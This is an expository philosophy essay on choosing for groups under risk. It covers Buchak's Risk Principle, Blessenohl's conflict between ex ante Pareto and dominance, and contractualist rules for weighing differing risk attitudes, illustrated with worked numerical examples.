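Buchak returned to the subject in two talks in July 2026. In the abstract of her Jack Smart Lecture at the Australian National University, she accepts that the cautious default lacks a justification and contains a "puzzling asymmetry". She claims that a connection with the fair distribution of goods among people can justify the default and explain the asymmetry. In the abstract of her conference talk earlier that month, she describes a single schema for cases where we know a person's attitude and cases where we don't. The public abstracts give her conclusions but not her arguments, and leave open how a known attitude changes what we owe to the worst-off self.

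### Behind a veil of ignorance

Buchak first used the Risk Principle to support a view about fair distribution, and only later argued from fair distribution to the principle. The earlier argument adapts a thought experiment developed by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose how to arrange their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it.

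Harsanyi gives each person behind the veil an equal chance of being anybody and assumes that they all maximise expected utility, so they choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls denies that they could assign such probabilities, and argues that they would choose the society whose worst position is best. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but has people maximise risk-weighted expected utility. Their actual attitudes to risk differ, so they might disagree about which society to choose. She avoids this by applying the Risk Principle, under which everyone behind the veil chooses with the most cautious reasonable attitude.

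Suppose half the members of a society have lives worth 4 and the other half have lives worth 16. This society has a value of 10 under Harsanyi's rule and 4 under Rawls's. Under Buchak's rule, with r(0.5) = 1/6, its value is 4 + 1/6 × 12 = 6. Buchak would therefore prefer a society in which everyone has 8, whereas Harsanyi would not. She would still prefer the unequal society to one in which everyone has 5, whereas Rawls would not. Her rule gives more weight to the worse-off but still gives some to the better-off. Stefánsson similarly uses his extended principle to argue for an egalitarian view.

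Buchak thinks her argument also explains why people accept more risk in their own lives than inequality in their society. In Nord's study, people gave the worst-off about five times as much weight as the best-off, but most were much less cautious about their own health. We should expect this if fairness requires the greatest reasonable caution and most people are less cautious than that. But her figure for the greatest reasonable caution is close to Nord's and has little support apart from that, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for the theory.

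Thoma points out that the argument also becomes circular if Buchak relies on possible selves. Priority for the worst-off self would support the Risk Principle, which would then support priority for the worst-off person. In the abstract of her lecture, Buchak describes the two sets of principles as supporting each other. This mutual support may satisfy someone who already finds both plausible, but it gives someone who doubts both no reason to accept either.

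Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the equal chances. To use Buchak's rule, people behind the veil must know how many members of society would be in each class under every principle they consider. For example, if only a tenth of the people in the unequal society had lives worth 4, its value with r(p) = p²·⁵ would rise from about 6 to about 13. Rawls's rule does not need this information, because it ranks principles only by how well off the lowest class is.

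Weithman doubts that anyone could work out the class sizes for some of the principles. He also argues that the people behind the veil should not use this information even if they had it. They are choosing the fundamental principles of justice for a society, and he thinks the moral ideals appropriate to that task demand more than impartiality. He allows that Buchak's rule may suit other questions about distribution. His objection does not affect the Risk Principle, since the paramedic doesn't need to imagine being anybody else.

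The veil also hides attitudes to risk that a real government could discover. Buchak defends this by arguing that we should first settle what is fair without considering these attitudes, and then let people gamble with their own shares as they like. But her argument covers only policies under which each person's outcome is certain once the veil is lifted. Most real policies leave people facing further risks. If a health ministry knows how its patients feel about those risks, it can no longer treat them all as maximally cautious under the Risk Principle, and must consider attitudes that may conflict.

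## Can we respect everyone's attitude to risk and still choose the better outcome?

A health minister cannot satisfy all her patients when they disagree about which risks are worth taking. Even when they all prefer the same policy, that policy can be certain to turn out worse than another, as the philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020. The minister must then choose either a policy nobody prefers or one she knows will have the worse result. This can happen even if the patients agree about all the probabilities and have the same attitude to risk.

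*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) presents a variant of Blessenohl's result as a conflict between three principles. Under ex ante Pareto, one option is better than another if everyone affected prefers it before anyone knows how things will turn out. Under statewise dominance, an option is better if its outcome is better in every state, where a state is one way the uncertainty could resolve, such as a particular lottery ticket winning. Under anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, regardless of who those people are.

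### Two people and one lottery

Mogensen illustrates the conflict with a case about two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, which is similar to cases by Jacob Nebel and Bradley (2022). The case combines the four options from the Allais lottery. Gamble F gives Afryea the guaranteed million (option A) and Beom-seok the small chance of five million (option C). Gamble E gives Afryea option B and Beom-seok option D.

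As before, let $0, $1M and $5M provide 0, 1 and 2 units of welfare, and let both people have r(p) = p². The last column shows how much each person values each gamble.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble E: total | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Gamble F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
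| Gamble F: Beom-seok | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gamble F: total | 1 | 3 | 1 | |

Both people prefer F, so F is better under ex ante Pareto. But whichever ticket wins, the two gambles lead to the same pair of welfare levels, differing at most in which person gets which level. Under anonymity, the gambles' outcomes are therefore equally good for every ticket, so F's outcomes cannot make it better.

Suppose we now add 0.001 to each person's welfare under E, whichever ticket wins. E is then worth 0.9911 to Afryea and 0.0131 to Beom-seok, and both still prefer F. But E now has the better outcome for every ticket, which we can show without comparing totals. If ticket 1 wins, F gives Afryea 1 and Beom-seok 0, while E gives them 0.001 and 1.001. Under anonymity, swapping the two people's positions under F leaves the outcome equally good, and after the swap both are better off with E. Adding any amount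 below 0.0079 produces the same conflict. If one of tickets 12–100 wins, which happens 89% of the time, Afryea and Beom-seok are both worse off under F, the gamble they preferred.

### Adding across people or across possibilities

The conflict arises because a planner can combine these numbers into a single value in two ways, which give different answers. She can work out how much each gamble is worth to each person and then add the two values. Without the bonus, this makes F worth 1.02 and E worth 1.0022. Or she can add up the two people's welfare for each ticket and then apply the risk function to the totals. Either gamble then offers a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 3, which is worth 1 + 0.1² × 2 = 1.02.

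Under E, ticket 1 is bad for Afryea and good for Beom-seok, so their luck cancels out in the total. But Afryea gets only her own share, and she gives a lot of extra weight to her 1% chance of getting nothing. If both people were risk-neutral, the order of adding would not matter, and each gamble would be worth 1.2. They would also disagree about which to choose, since E would be worth 1.09 to Afryea, more than the guaranteed million, while Beom-seok would prefer F.

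Mogensen argues that if we want to respect people's attitudes to risk, we should start with what each gamble is worth to each person. Pettigrew instead averages people's attitudes and applies the result to total welfare. In a reply that Mogensen reports, Pettigrew says that a planner has to justify her risk function to the people affected, but not the whole choice, because a theory of the good may already settle how to value outcomes. Mogensen answers that this would be a poor defence of choosing E. The planner could say that she had applied Afryea and Beom-seok's shared risk function to their total welfare. But E and F tie by that test under any risk function, so using theirs shows no particular concern for their attitudes. Nor does it once the bonus is added, because E then wins under any risk function.

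These results contrast with a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) state it, if each person's preferences and society's ranking all follow expected utility, and society's ranking respects the preferences people share, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Cibinel describes a stronger version, due to Fleurbaey, in which society's ranking need only satisfy statewise dominance, not all of expected utility theory. The case of Afryea and Beom-seok drops the assumption that individuals maximise expected utility.

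Egalitarians already had a problem with Harsanyi's theorem, because a sum of utilities does not depend on how equally utility is distributed. Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that they have to give up either ex ante Pareto or some of the usual conditions on rational choice. Blessenohl's result extends this problem to people who care only about total utility.

A little background uncertainty can disrupt the Allais choices, but the conflict doesn't depend on them. Ittay Nissan-Rozen shows this in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* with two patients and two equally likely states. An unequal plan gives the first patient 0 in one state and 7 in the other, and gives the second patient 2.7 in both. An equal plan gives each patient 1.9 in the first state and 4.9 in the second. The first patient is risk-neutral and values the unequal plan at 3.5 and the equal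 plan at 3.4. The second patient weights probabilities by r(p) = p² and values the plans at 2.7 and 2.65. Both patients therefore prefer the unequal plan. But the equal plan produces a larger total in each state (3.8 against 2.7, and 9.8 against 9.7) and divides it equally. It's hard to think of a view about fair distribution on which its results are worse.

Ruling out extreme attitudes would not help. Nissan-Rozen proves that if one patient is risk-neutral and the other gives even slightly more weight to one of two equally likely states, we can construct such a case. He reports that under Buchak's theory the conflict disappears if everyone has the same cautious attitude, but he thinks this would be hard to require because risk neutrality seems at least permissible. The conflict also disappears if the better plan divides welfare equally in every state, but narrowing the gap is not always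 enough. Suppose E gives a bonus of 0.002 to whichever of Afryea and Beom-seok has less. E then has a larger total and a smaller gap than F for every ticket, yet both people still prefer F (they value F at 1 and 0.02, and E at 0.9901 and 0.0141).

### A coin toss between two patients

Cibinel also gives a simpler case, in which two ill patients each have a welfare of 0. One medicine will fully cure one of them, raising that patient's welfare to 10, and leave the other ill. Each patient has an even chance of being the one cured. A second medicine is certain to give both a partial recovery, raising each patient's welfare to 5. If we write the first patient's welfare before the second's, the choice is between an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) and a guaranteed (5, 5).

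Suppose both patients are bold, with r(p) = √p. Each values the coin toss at about 7.07, so the toss is better than the guaranteed recovery under ex ante Pareto. Cibinel assumes that an option is better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better. Anonymity makes (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, so both must be better than (5, 5). If both patients are instead cautious, with r(p) = p², each values the coin toss at 2.5 and prefers the guaranteed recovery. By the same reasoning, (5, 5) must then be better than (10, 0) and (0, 10). The ranking of the outcomes has reversed even though the welfare levels are the same.

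Many economists and philosophers are welfarists, meaning they think how good an outcome is depends only on how well off people are in it. A welfarist must rank (10, 0) and (5, 5) the same way whatever the patients' attitudes to risk, so she has to override the shared preference of either the bold pair or the cautious pair. Cibinel concludes that *either welfare is not all that matters, or we must sometimes override a unanimous and rational preference*.

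This argument applies even if people maximise expected utility. A patient whose utility is the square root of her welfare values the coin toss at 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and the partial recovery at √5, or about 2.24. She obeys every axiom of the orthodox theory but is still averse to risks to her welfare. Harsanyi excluded such patients by equating utility with welfare, an assumption philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had no good reason for this assumption, and Cibinel builds on their criticism.

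### What it costs to keep ex ante Pareto

If we never override a unanimous rational preference, something besides welfare has to affect how good outcomes are. Cibinel looks at two ways to allow for this.

What he calls the Risk-Priority View converts each person's welfare into a utility that also reflects her attitude to risk, and then adds up the utilities. Suppose welfare levels of 2 and 10 convert to utilities of 2 and 10 for a risk-neutral patient, but 3 and 8 for a cautious one. A doctor has one dose of a drug, and the patient who doesn't get it will have a welfare level of 0. On this view, the doctor should give the drug to the risk-neutral patient if it would raise either patient's welfare to 10, but to the cautious patient if it would raise it only to 2. In each case the drug would benefit them equally and neither faces any risk, so it is hard to see why their attitudes to risk should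 decide who gets it.

The Unanimity Rule ranks one option at least as high as another only if nobody prefers the other, and it ranks outcomes by the options that led to them. It treats the two patients alike when the doctor gives out the drug, but it ignores how well off people end up. Suppose everyone in a town prefers a gamble with an even chance that everyone gets 20 or everyone gets 0 to a guaranteed 8 each, and the gamble fails. The rule still ranks the outcome in which everyone has 0 above the one in which everyone would have had 8. It also leaves most options unranked, because people rarely all agree.

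Cibinel proves that any theory that keeps ex ante Pareto and dominance has at least one of two problems. Either it lets attitudes to risk affect who should benefit when there is no risk, or it sometimes ranks one outcome above another even though everyone is equally well off in both. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had already shown that a theory with the second problem will sometimes fail to prefer an outcome in which everyone is better off, if small changes in welfare can make only small differences to its ranking.

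That may be tolerable if respect for people's choices has only a little weight. Many people would accept a slightly worse result for everyone if it came from a risk they had all agreed to take. Cibinel has also defended a theory elsewhere based on the complaints people could make. But ex ante Pareto is fully satisfied only if the value of respecting a choice outweighs any opposing difference in welfare.

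### Overriding what everybody prefers

We already have good reason to override unanimous preferences that depend on conflicting beliefs. Suppose one neighbour is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and another is 90% sure that it won't. They each bet 10 units of welfare, and a bookmaker keeps 1 of the 20. Each expects to gain 7.1 on average, so both want the bet, although together they are certain to lose 1. They both want it only because their beliefs about the weather conflict, and at least one is badly wrong about the chance of rain. The philosopher John Broome described this kind of conflict in 1987. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that the ex ante and ex post versions of Pareto are compatible under risk but not under wider uncertainty, where people may assign their own probabilities.

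Afryea and Beom-seok accept the same probabilities and know how much welfare each prize would bring. Cibinel defends ex ante Pareto only for cases like theirs, in which everyone has the same evidence as the planner, understands their own good, and has coherent and reasonable preferences. A planner who overrides their preferences can't say that they have misjudged the lottery or that she knows something they don't.

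Pettigrew thinks the planner may still override people's preferences. In his view, two people with the same evidence can rationally assign different probabilities, so anyone who aims at the greatest total welfare will sometimes have to go against what everyone rationally prefers, even if they are all risk-neutral. Mogensen does not dispute this. He objects only to a planner who justifies her choice of risk function by appealing to respect for people's attitudes to risk, and then goes against the preference those attitudes produce.

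This objection seems right. If the planner were choosing for Afryea alone, she would defer to Afryea and give her option A instead of option B. If she were choosing for Beom-seok alone, she would give him option C instead of option D. Gamble F combines these two choices. A planner who thinks she owes each of them deference when choosing for them separately needs to explain why she owes neither of them deference when choosing for both. She could say that she now has a total to consider, but neither of them asked her to consider it.

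Inequality is another reason to override people's preferences. Even if both of Cibinel's patients are bold, a planner might refuse them the coin toss because it is certain to leave one of them ill. *Challenging the Pareto Principle in Risky Social Situations* (Weizsäcker, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2025) reports experiments in which members of the public overruled others' shared preference for a risk in about 60% of cases, although the risk affected no one else. Concern about inequality and final outcomes strongly influenced these decisions, and the results were similar in the United States and Norway and across political views.

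A plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a registry of economics experiments, appears to describe the design. Online workers choose between a safe scheme that pays each of them $2 and a risky one in which a random draw gives one worker $5 and the other $1. The researchers pair workers who made the same choice. If both prefer the risk, a third person, the spectator, decides which scheme to use. Only some spectators know who would win the draw. A separate group of spectators makes the same decisions without learning what the workers prefer, so the researchers can measure how much the workers' wishes matter. The researchers expected fewer Americans than Norwegians to override the workers.

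If this was the design, the risky scheme paid $6 in total and the safe one paid $4. The spectators who refused the risk gave up a third of the money and went against the workers' wishes in order to make the payments equal. The workers did not need to be bold to want the risk, since even a risk-averse worker with r(p) = p² would value it at 1 + 0.25 × 4 = $2, the same as the safe payment. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many people will override a unanimous preference to prevent inequality. In an earlier experiment, *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2010) similarly found that most participants favoured some redistribution after people had taken risks, although many cared only about the opportunities people had beforehand.

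Equality gives no reason to choose E for Afryea and Beom-seok, because the gap between them is the same under both gambles. With the bonus of 0.001 each, the only reason to override them is that E produces slightly more welfare with the same inequality. Whether the public would overrule people for that reason is an open question.

### Choosing what is sure to turn out worse

A planner could instead choose F and give up statewise dominance. Mogensen thinks that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours this choice, and is therefore incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what we ought to choose. He connects such respect with T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, on which we must be able to justify our choices to each person affected. A planner who chooses F can tell both Afryea and Beom-seok that it was the better gamble by their own standards.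 If she chooses E, she can tell them only that the two of them together were certain to do better.

Nissan-Rozen connects the conflict to the question of whether a group has interests apart from its members' interests. E is certain to be better for Afryea and Beom-seok taken together, but a worse prospect for each. If a group has no interests of its own, it is hard to say on whose behalf the planner would choose E.

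This is a good argument for F as long as nobody knows which ticket will win. But suppose the planner can find out before she chooses. With the bonus, E has the better outcome whichever ticket wins, so if she looks and then chooses by outcome, she will always choose E. Afryea and Beom-seok would both rather she didn't look than have her look and act on what she learned. Rhoda turned down free information about the lottery for a similar reason, but the planner would be staying ignorant for the sake of other people. If she did look and saw that the winning ticket was one of tickets 12 to 100, both would want her to switch to E.

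A planner who rejects dominance therefore has to accept that facts she could easily learn would change her choice in a way she can already predict. Non-consequentialists may find this acceptable. A doctor who respects a competent patient's refusal of treatment also sometimes knowingly accepts a worse outcome. But the decision about treatment belonged to the patient, while the planner has to choose between E and F herself.

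### Returning to risk neutrality

The conflict disappears if everyone affected is risk-neutral about their own welfare, but not if only the planner is. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, show that weak dominance conditions over risks and over individuals, along with some other axioms, imply that society should rank policies by expected total welfare. A planner who follows this rule will choose E with the bonus, because its expected total is 1.202 and F's is 1.2. Afryea and Beom-seok will still prefer F, so she will be overriding their preference.

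To remove the conflict, a defender of risk neutrality has to show that people's preferences should be neutral too. He could argue that Afryea's caution is irrational, but the arguments for this are not decisive. Or he could say that her caution already affects her welfare, perhaps because she minds being in danger. Stefánsson and Bradley's theory allows this, and Cibinel credits Cohen and colleagues with using the idea to answer Nissan-Rozen.

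The idea works in Afryea and Beom-seok's case if the danger is bad enough for them. Suppose being in danger lowers a person's welfare, whichever ticket wins, by the difference between the average welfare the gamble offers them and what the gamble is worth to them. Under E, danger lowers Afryea's welfare by 0.0999 and Beom-seok's by 0.0979, or about 0.198 in total. Under F, Afryea is in no danger and Beom-seok's welfare falls by 0.18. Once we include these losses, F has the better outcome for every ticket, even if E comes with the bonus. The planner can then choose F without violating either ex ante Pareto or dominance.

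Cibinel doubts that attitudes to risk affect welfare in this way. Suppose you care only about how well someone's life is going, and you know that she is in some pain. You could learn either that she is cautious and in less pain, or that she is bold and in more pain. It seems you should hope for less pain, whatever her attitude to risk. But if boldness can make up for pain when we measure her welfare, you should sometimes be indifferent between the two. Fleurbaey and Zuber raise a related difficulty in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021). They prove that no measure of a person's well-being can satisfy their conditions of rationality, respect her preferences, and also ignore her attitude to risk when she faces no risk. Cibinel reads them as concluding that measures of welfare must take attitudes to risk into account.

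Cibinel admits that his example is not conclusive. It is a strong objection to treating every attitude to risk as part of a person's welfare, but a weaker one to counting danger as bad for someone who minds the danger itself.

If Afryea and Beom-seok mind the danger enough, the planner can respect their attitudes and still choose the better outcome. If their caution is only a way of pursuing welfare, these two aims do conflict, but she also has less reason to defer to them. She should therefore find out which is true before overriding them to increase total welfare.

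## How can one choice be justified to people whose attitudes to risk differ?

Afryea and Beom-seok wanted the same gamble, but people affected by a public choice often want different ones, and a planner usually can't give each of them the amount of risk they would choose. For example, if a city has one flood barrier, everyone behind it lives with the same chance that it will fail. Whatever height the planner chooses, some residents will think it too dangerous, and others will think they have given up too much for safety.

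Suppose three neighbours, Ruth, Omar and Lena, share a well with poor water. Drilling deeper has a 90% chance of improving the water, which would raise each neighbour's welfare by 2 units, and a 10% chance of ruining the well, which would lower it by 8. Leaving the well alone is worth 0 to each of them, and they all accept these figures. Drilling is worth −8 + r(0.9) × 10 to a neighbour, where r(0.9) is the weight that neighbour gives the 90% chance, so a neighbour wants to drill if that weight is above 0.8.

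| Neighbour | Risk function | Weight on the 90% chance | Value of drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | r(p) = p | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| Omar | r(p) = p² | 0.810 | 0.10 |
| Lena | r(p) = p³ | 0.729 | −0.71 |

Ruth and Omar want to drill and Lena does not. They can't drill for two of them only.

### A veto for everyone

Under a veto rule, an option that exposes people to risk is permissible only if everyone affected prefers it to leaving things as they are. Lena would refuse, so the neighbours may not drill. Ignoring unreasonable attitudes would not change this result. Lena is slightly more cautious than Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution, but someone at that limit, with r(p) = p²·⁵, would give the 90% chance a weight of 0.77 and also refuse.

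The rule has some appeal in very small groups. In *What we together risk*, Pettigrew recalls climbing a mountain on Skye with a friend, Alex, when mist and rain came in. They agreed about how good and how likely each outcome was, but Alex wanted to go on and Pettigrew wanted to turn back. Pettigrew thinks that if Alex had been leading on the rope and had to decide for both of them, Alex should have turned back. When Pettigrew and his partner disagreed about whether to move from Bristol to Paris, Pettigrew was again the more cautious, but he thinks his partner, who wanted to go, could permissibly have chosen either city for them both.

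His explanation is that the climb might have injured them, while Paris could at worst have been less enjoyable than Bristol. The cautious person's preference would then prevail only when an option might cause harm. As Pettigrew notes, this requires a fixed level of welfare below which someone counts as harmed, since otherwise any disappointment would be a harm. Suppose that level is 10 and a ruined well lowers the neighbours' welfare by 8. Lena has no veto if they start at 20, because they would end at 12, but she has one if they start at 15, because they would end at 7.

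Even this narrower veto fails in large groups. Pettigrew imagines five million people deciding whether to replace their coal-fired power stations with nuclear ones. They agree about the chance of an accident and how bad it would be, but 4.5 million want nuclear and half a million, who are more cautious, want to keep coal. An accident would clearly be a harm, so under this veto the minority could block the plan. Pettigrew thinks building the nuclear stations anyway would be acceptable. He admits that this undermines his explanation, because if exposing people to harm requires their consent, it is hard to see why that should change when enough other people are in favour.

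One person's refusal is enough for a veto, and a larger population is more likely to include someone cautious enough to refuse, or someone who would bear part of the risk and get none of the benefit. The veto would therefore stop almost every large project. It might also rule out doing nothing. Coal smoke harms people too, and if those who object to it also have a veto, the planner has no permissible option. She could exempt the status quo, but only by assuming that the risks people already live with need no justification.

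### Before the outcome and after it

Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, an act can be permissible without everyone's consent, but only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it (Steuwer 2021, *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*). One natural way to apply this test is to find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option for which that complaint is weakest. Lena's refusal therefore does not by itself decide the matter, because Ruth may have a stronger complaint against leaving the well alone.

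The comparison is between individuals, so small complaints do not add up. In an example of Scanlon's, a worker called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. If we added up the viewers' annoyance, it might justify leaving him there, but no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

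Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. Some try to justify a risk to each person before the outcome is known by looking at that person's prospects. Steuwer lists Johann Frick and Aaron James among them. Others, including Michael Otsuka, try to justify the outcome afterwards by anticipating the complaint of whoever ends up worst off.

Otsuka devised a case in which these approaches conflict. A government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. The second puts 40 million Californians under a roulette wheel that is certain to kill one of them. Before the wheel spins, each Californian faces only a one in 40 million chance of death, so Bob's complaint is the strongest. Afterwards, one Californian will be dead, and that person's complaint is stronger than Bob's. Otsuka thinks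 the government should spare the Californians.

Steuwer sides with the first approach about the wheel but makes an exception when the victim's fate is already fixed. If a dust cloud would kill the one Californian with a particular genetic condition, that person is certain to die, and their complaint is no weaker because we don't know who they are. Steuwer also finds it hard to treat guaranteed harm as a special category. If a coin toss is certain to harm one of two people, adding a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody should not change whether we may toss it.

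The same division would arise if ten neighbours had separate wells, and drilling were certain to improve nine and dry up one at random. If all ten are like Ruth, each values drilling at 1, and drilling is easy to justify to them beforehand. Afterwards, one neighbour has lost 8 so that the others could gain 2 each, and her complaint is stronger than any of theirs would have been if nobody had drilled.

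Looking at prospects does not settle how to treat people with different attitudes to risk. Contractualists commonly discount a complaint by the improbability of the harm, so that a 10% chance of losing something counts for a tenth of the complaint against losing it for certain. Ruth would weigh it the same way, so this discounting favours her attitude to risk over Lena's. Lena gives the 10% chance a weight of 1 − 0.729, or 0.271, so for her the discounted complaint is little more than a third of the right size.

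### The population's average attitude

In *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021), Tobey Scharding objects that earlier contractualist accounts set thresholds for acceptable risk without allowing for differences in how people feel about risk, so some people could reasonably reject the thresholds. But if a risk had to be acceptable to every individual, the most cautious people would set the limit for everyone, and very little would be permissible. Scharding therefore replaces each person's consent with the requirement that a risk be acceptable given the population's average attitude to risk.

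For the three neighbours, the average weight on the 90% chance is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) / 3, or 0.813. This is above 0.8, so they may drill.

How much risk is permissible depends on what we mean by the "average attitude". Averaging the three risk functions, as above, allows the neighbours to drill as long as the chance of ruining the well is below about 10.7%. We could instead ask each neighbour for the highest chance she would accept and average the answers. Ruth would accept up to 20%, Omar 10.6% and Lena 7.2%, so the limit would be 12.6%.

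The harder problem is justifying the average to Lena, because Scanlon's test requires that a principle be justifiable to each person. If Lena could reasonably reject a threshold set for someone like Ruth, she may be able to reject one set halfway between them for the same reason. Scharding's rule therefore needs a further defence, perhaps that each person must be able to accept the rule for selecting risks, even if she would refuse some of the risks it selects.

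### Extra weight for the cautious

Pettigrew also averages people's risk functions, but gives more weight to cautious people when a decision might harm members of the group. As Mogensen reports the rule, the group's risk function could be

r_G(p) = λ₁r₁(p) + λ₂r₂(p) + … + λₙrₙ(p)

where the weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for people who are more averse to risk. The planner then uses r_G to evaluate the total welfare that each option might produce.

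Pettigrew doesn't fix the weights. Suppose Omar counts twice as much as Ruth, and Lena three times as much as Ruth. The group's weight on the 90% chance is then 0.9/6 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/2, or about 0.785, so the neighbours may not drill. But if the weights are 25% for Ruth, 35% for Omar and 40% for Lena, the result is 0.8001, just enough to permit drilling. So whether they may drill can depend on how much extra weight caution deserves, which seems to be a moral question that we can't settle by consulting the neighbours' own attitudes.

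The rule does account for Pettigrew's reactions to the mountain and the power stations, because it gives cautious people more influence than their numbers would, but not a veto. Suppose each cautious person is like Lena, everyone else is like Ruth, and each cautious person counts five times as much as anyone else. With one person of each kind, as on the mountain, the group gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.76, and a gamble like the drilling is impermissible. If nine out of ten people are like Ruth, as with the power stations, the weight rises to 0.84 and the gamble is permissible.

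### Is it enough to justify the risk function?

Mogensen objects that a planner who applies the group's risk function to total welfare can end up going against a preference that everyone shares. The same problem arose in Afryea and Beom-seok's case.

Suppose the ten neighbours with separate wells are all like Lena. Each values drilling at −0.71, so all ten oppose it. But the total is certain to be 9 × 2 − 8 = 10 if they drill and 0 if they don't. A planner who follows Pettigrew's rule will therefore choose drilling against all ten neighbours' wishes, even though she uses their shared attitude to risk, r(p) = p³.

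Pettigrew accepts results like this. His reply to Mogensen, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), describes two cautious people, Asa and Bea. A planner can give them 2 units each, or choose a gamble that gives 5 to one and nothing to the other, depending on whether the stock market rises. Both prefer the sure 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5, against 4 for the safe option, so a planner who cares about total welfare will choose it whatever the planner's risk function.

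Pettigrew defends this by arguing that utilitarianism gives planners an aim but doesn't fully determine how to pursue it under uncertainty. Suppose Asa thinks the market has a 50% chance of rising, while Bea, who has the same evidence but began with different assumptions, thinks it has a 25% chance. If both estimates are rational, the aim of maximising total welfare doesn't tell the planner which to use. She may look for probabilities that she can justify to them both, without changing her view of which outcomes are good. Pettigrew argues that she can choose a risk function in the same way, so he thinks she mainly has to justify this choice to Asa and Bea. If they protest that they both preferred the other option, she can reply that they were "not considering the same decision problem", because each was thinking about their own welfare while she was thinking about the total.

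Mogensen gives two answers. First, a consequentialist holds that moral reasons come only from the effective pursuit of good outcomes. If that pursuit gives no reason to prefer a particular risk function, a consequentialist should conclude that the planner may use any of them. Second, a duty to use a risk function she can justify to others has to come from some ideal of respect for those people. Once the planner accepts such an ideal, Mogensen finds it implausible that it would apply to her risk function but not to her decision.

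The first answer does little damage to Pettigrew's view, because he could accept that respect is a separate moral reason and still hold that total welfare is what makes outcomes good. The second is more damaging, because although he is right that a planner who cares about total welfare has a different problem from the neighbours, it follows that consulting them about risk does not change what she does in the cases where they most need protection from her.

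A planner could avoid the objection by first working out what drilling is worth to each person, as Mogensen recommends. For the shared well, the result is the same as before because everyone has the same luck. For the ten wells, the result is −0.71, so she would not drill. But this method conflicts with consequentialism. That conflict matters to Pettigrew because he developed his rule for an argument that total utilitarians should favour human extinction.

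### Comparing complaints

Contractualists can use the repaired method more freely, because they never claimed that only the total matters. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, bases a theory on the complaints that individuals would have about a choice, and lets their attitudes to risk affect the strength of those complaints. Intuitively, someone who wanted to take a gamble has less to complain about when it fails than someone who did not.

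Cibinel offers this as a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma, in which a planner must choose between an option nobody prefers and one that is sure to turn out worse. In the earlier example, gamble E gives Afryea and Beom-seok a bonus of 0.001 each. If one of tickets 12 to 100 wins, F leaves both slightly worse off, but both wanted F, so neither has much of a complaint.

E would produce more serious complaints. If ticket 1 wins, Afryea gets 0.001 when she could have had 1, because the planner took a risk she did not want to take. If one of tickets 2 to 11 wins, Beom-seok gets 1.001 when he could have had 2, and he too wanted the other gamble. Once these complaints count, E no longer has the better result for every ticket. So the planner can choose F without choosing something that is sure to turn out worse in every respect that matters.

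The escape depends on denying that welfare alone determines how good an outcome is. Cibinel later calls the proposal a non-welfarist response of a kind that Blessenohl had mentioned briefly, and says that it needs supplementing to become a full theory of social choice. He groups it with the Unanimity Rule, but it should handle disagreement better than that rule does, because complaints can be compared when people want different things. However, it needs an account of how much welfare the absence of a complaint can outweigh.

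Suppose we try to settle the dispute over the shared well by comparing complaints, and measure each person's complaint by how much worse the chosen option is than the alternative, given her own attitude to risk. This is only one possible measure, and Cibinel's account does not depend on it. If the neighbours drill, Lena has a complaint of 0.71. If they don't, Ruth has a complaint of 1 and Omar one of 0.1. Ruth's is the strongest, so they should drill.

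On this measure, the number of people on each side makes no difference. Suppose success were worth only 1.5 and failure cost 8.5. Ruth would value drilling at 0.5 and Lena at −1.21. Lena's complaint would then be the strongest, even if she had a million neighbours like Ruth. The same reasoning protects Jones from the football viewers, but here it gives one very cautious person nearly a veto, and the nuclear power stations might never be built. To avoid that, a contractualist has to let complaints of similar strength add up, while still refusing to add trivial ones together against a serious one.

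### What each minority could accept

The rules differ in how they treat minorities, which we can see by changing who lives around the shared well. The weighted average below again gives Omar twice as much weight as Ruth, and Lena three times as much.

| Rule | Ruth, Omar and Lena | Ruth and two people like Lena | Lena and two people like Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Don't drill | Don't drill | Don't drill |
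| Average attitude | Drill (0.813) | Don't drill (0.786) | Drill (0.843) |
| Weighted average | Don't drill (0.785) | Don't drill (0.753) | Don't drill (0.797) |
| Strongest complaint | Drill | Drill | Drill |

A bolder minority has little reason to accept a veto, which ignores its attitude whenever anyone else is more cautious. It could also object that the weighted average counts Lena's caution twice, once through her risk function and again through the extra weight. The only answer seems to be that people need a stronger justification for harm they would have refused to risk than for a benefit they missed, and Ruth may not agree. She could more easily accept the plain average, which counts her attitude as much as anyone's. It goes against her when both her neighbours are like Lena, but including her raises the group's weight on the 90% chance from 0.729 to 0.786, which is enough to permit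 a slightly safer project.

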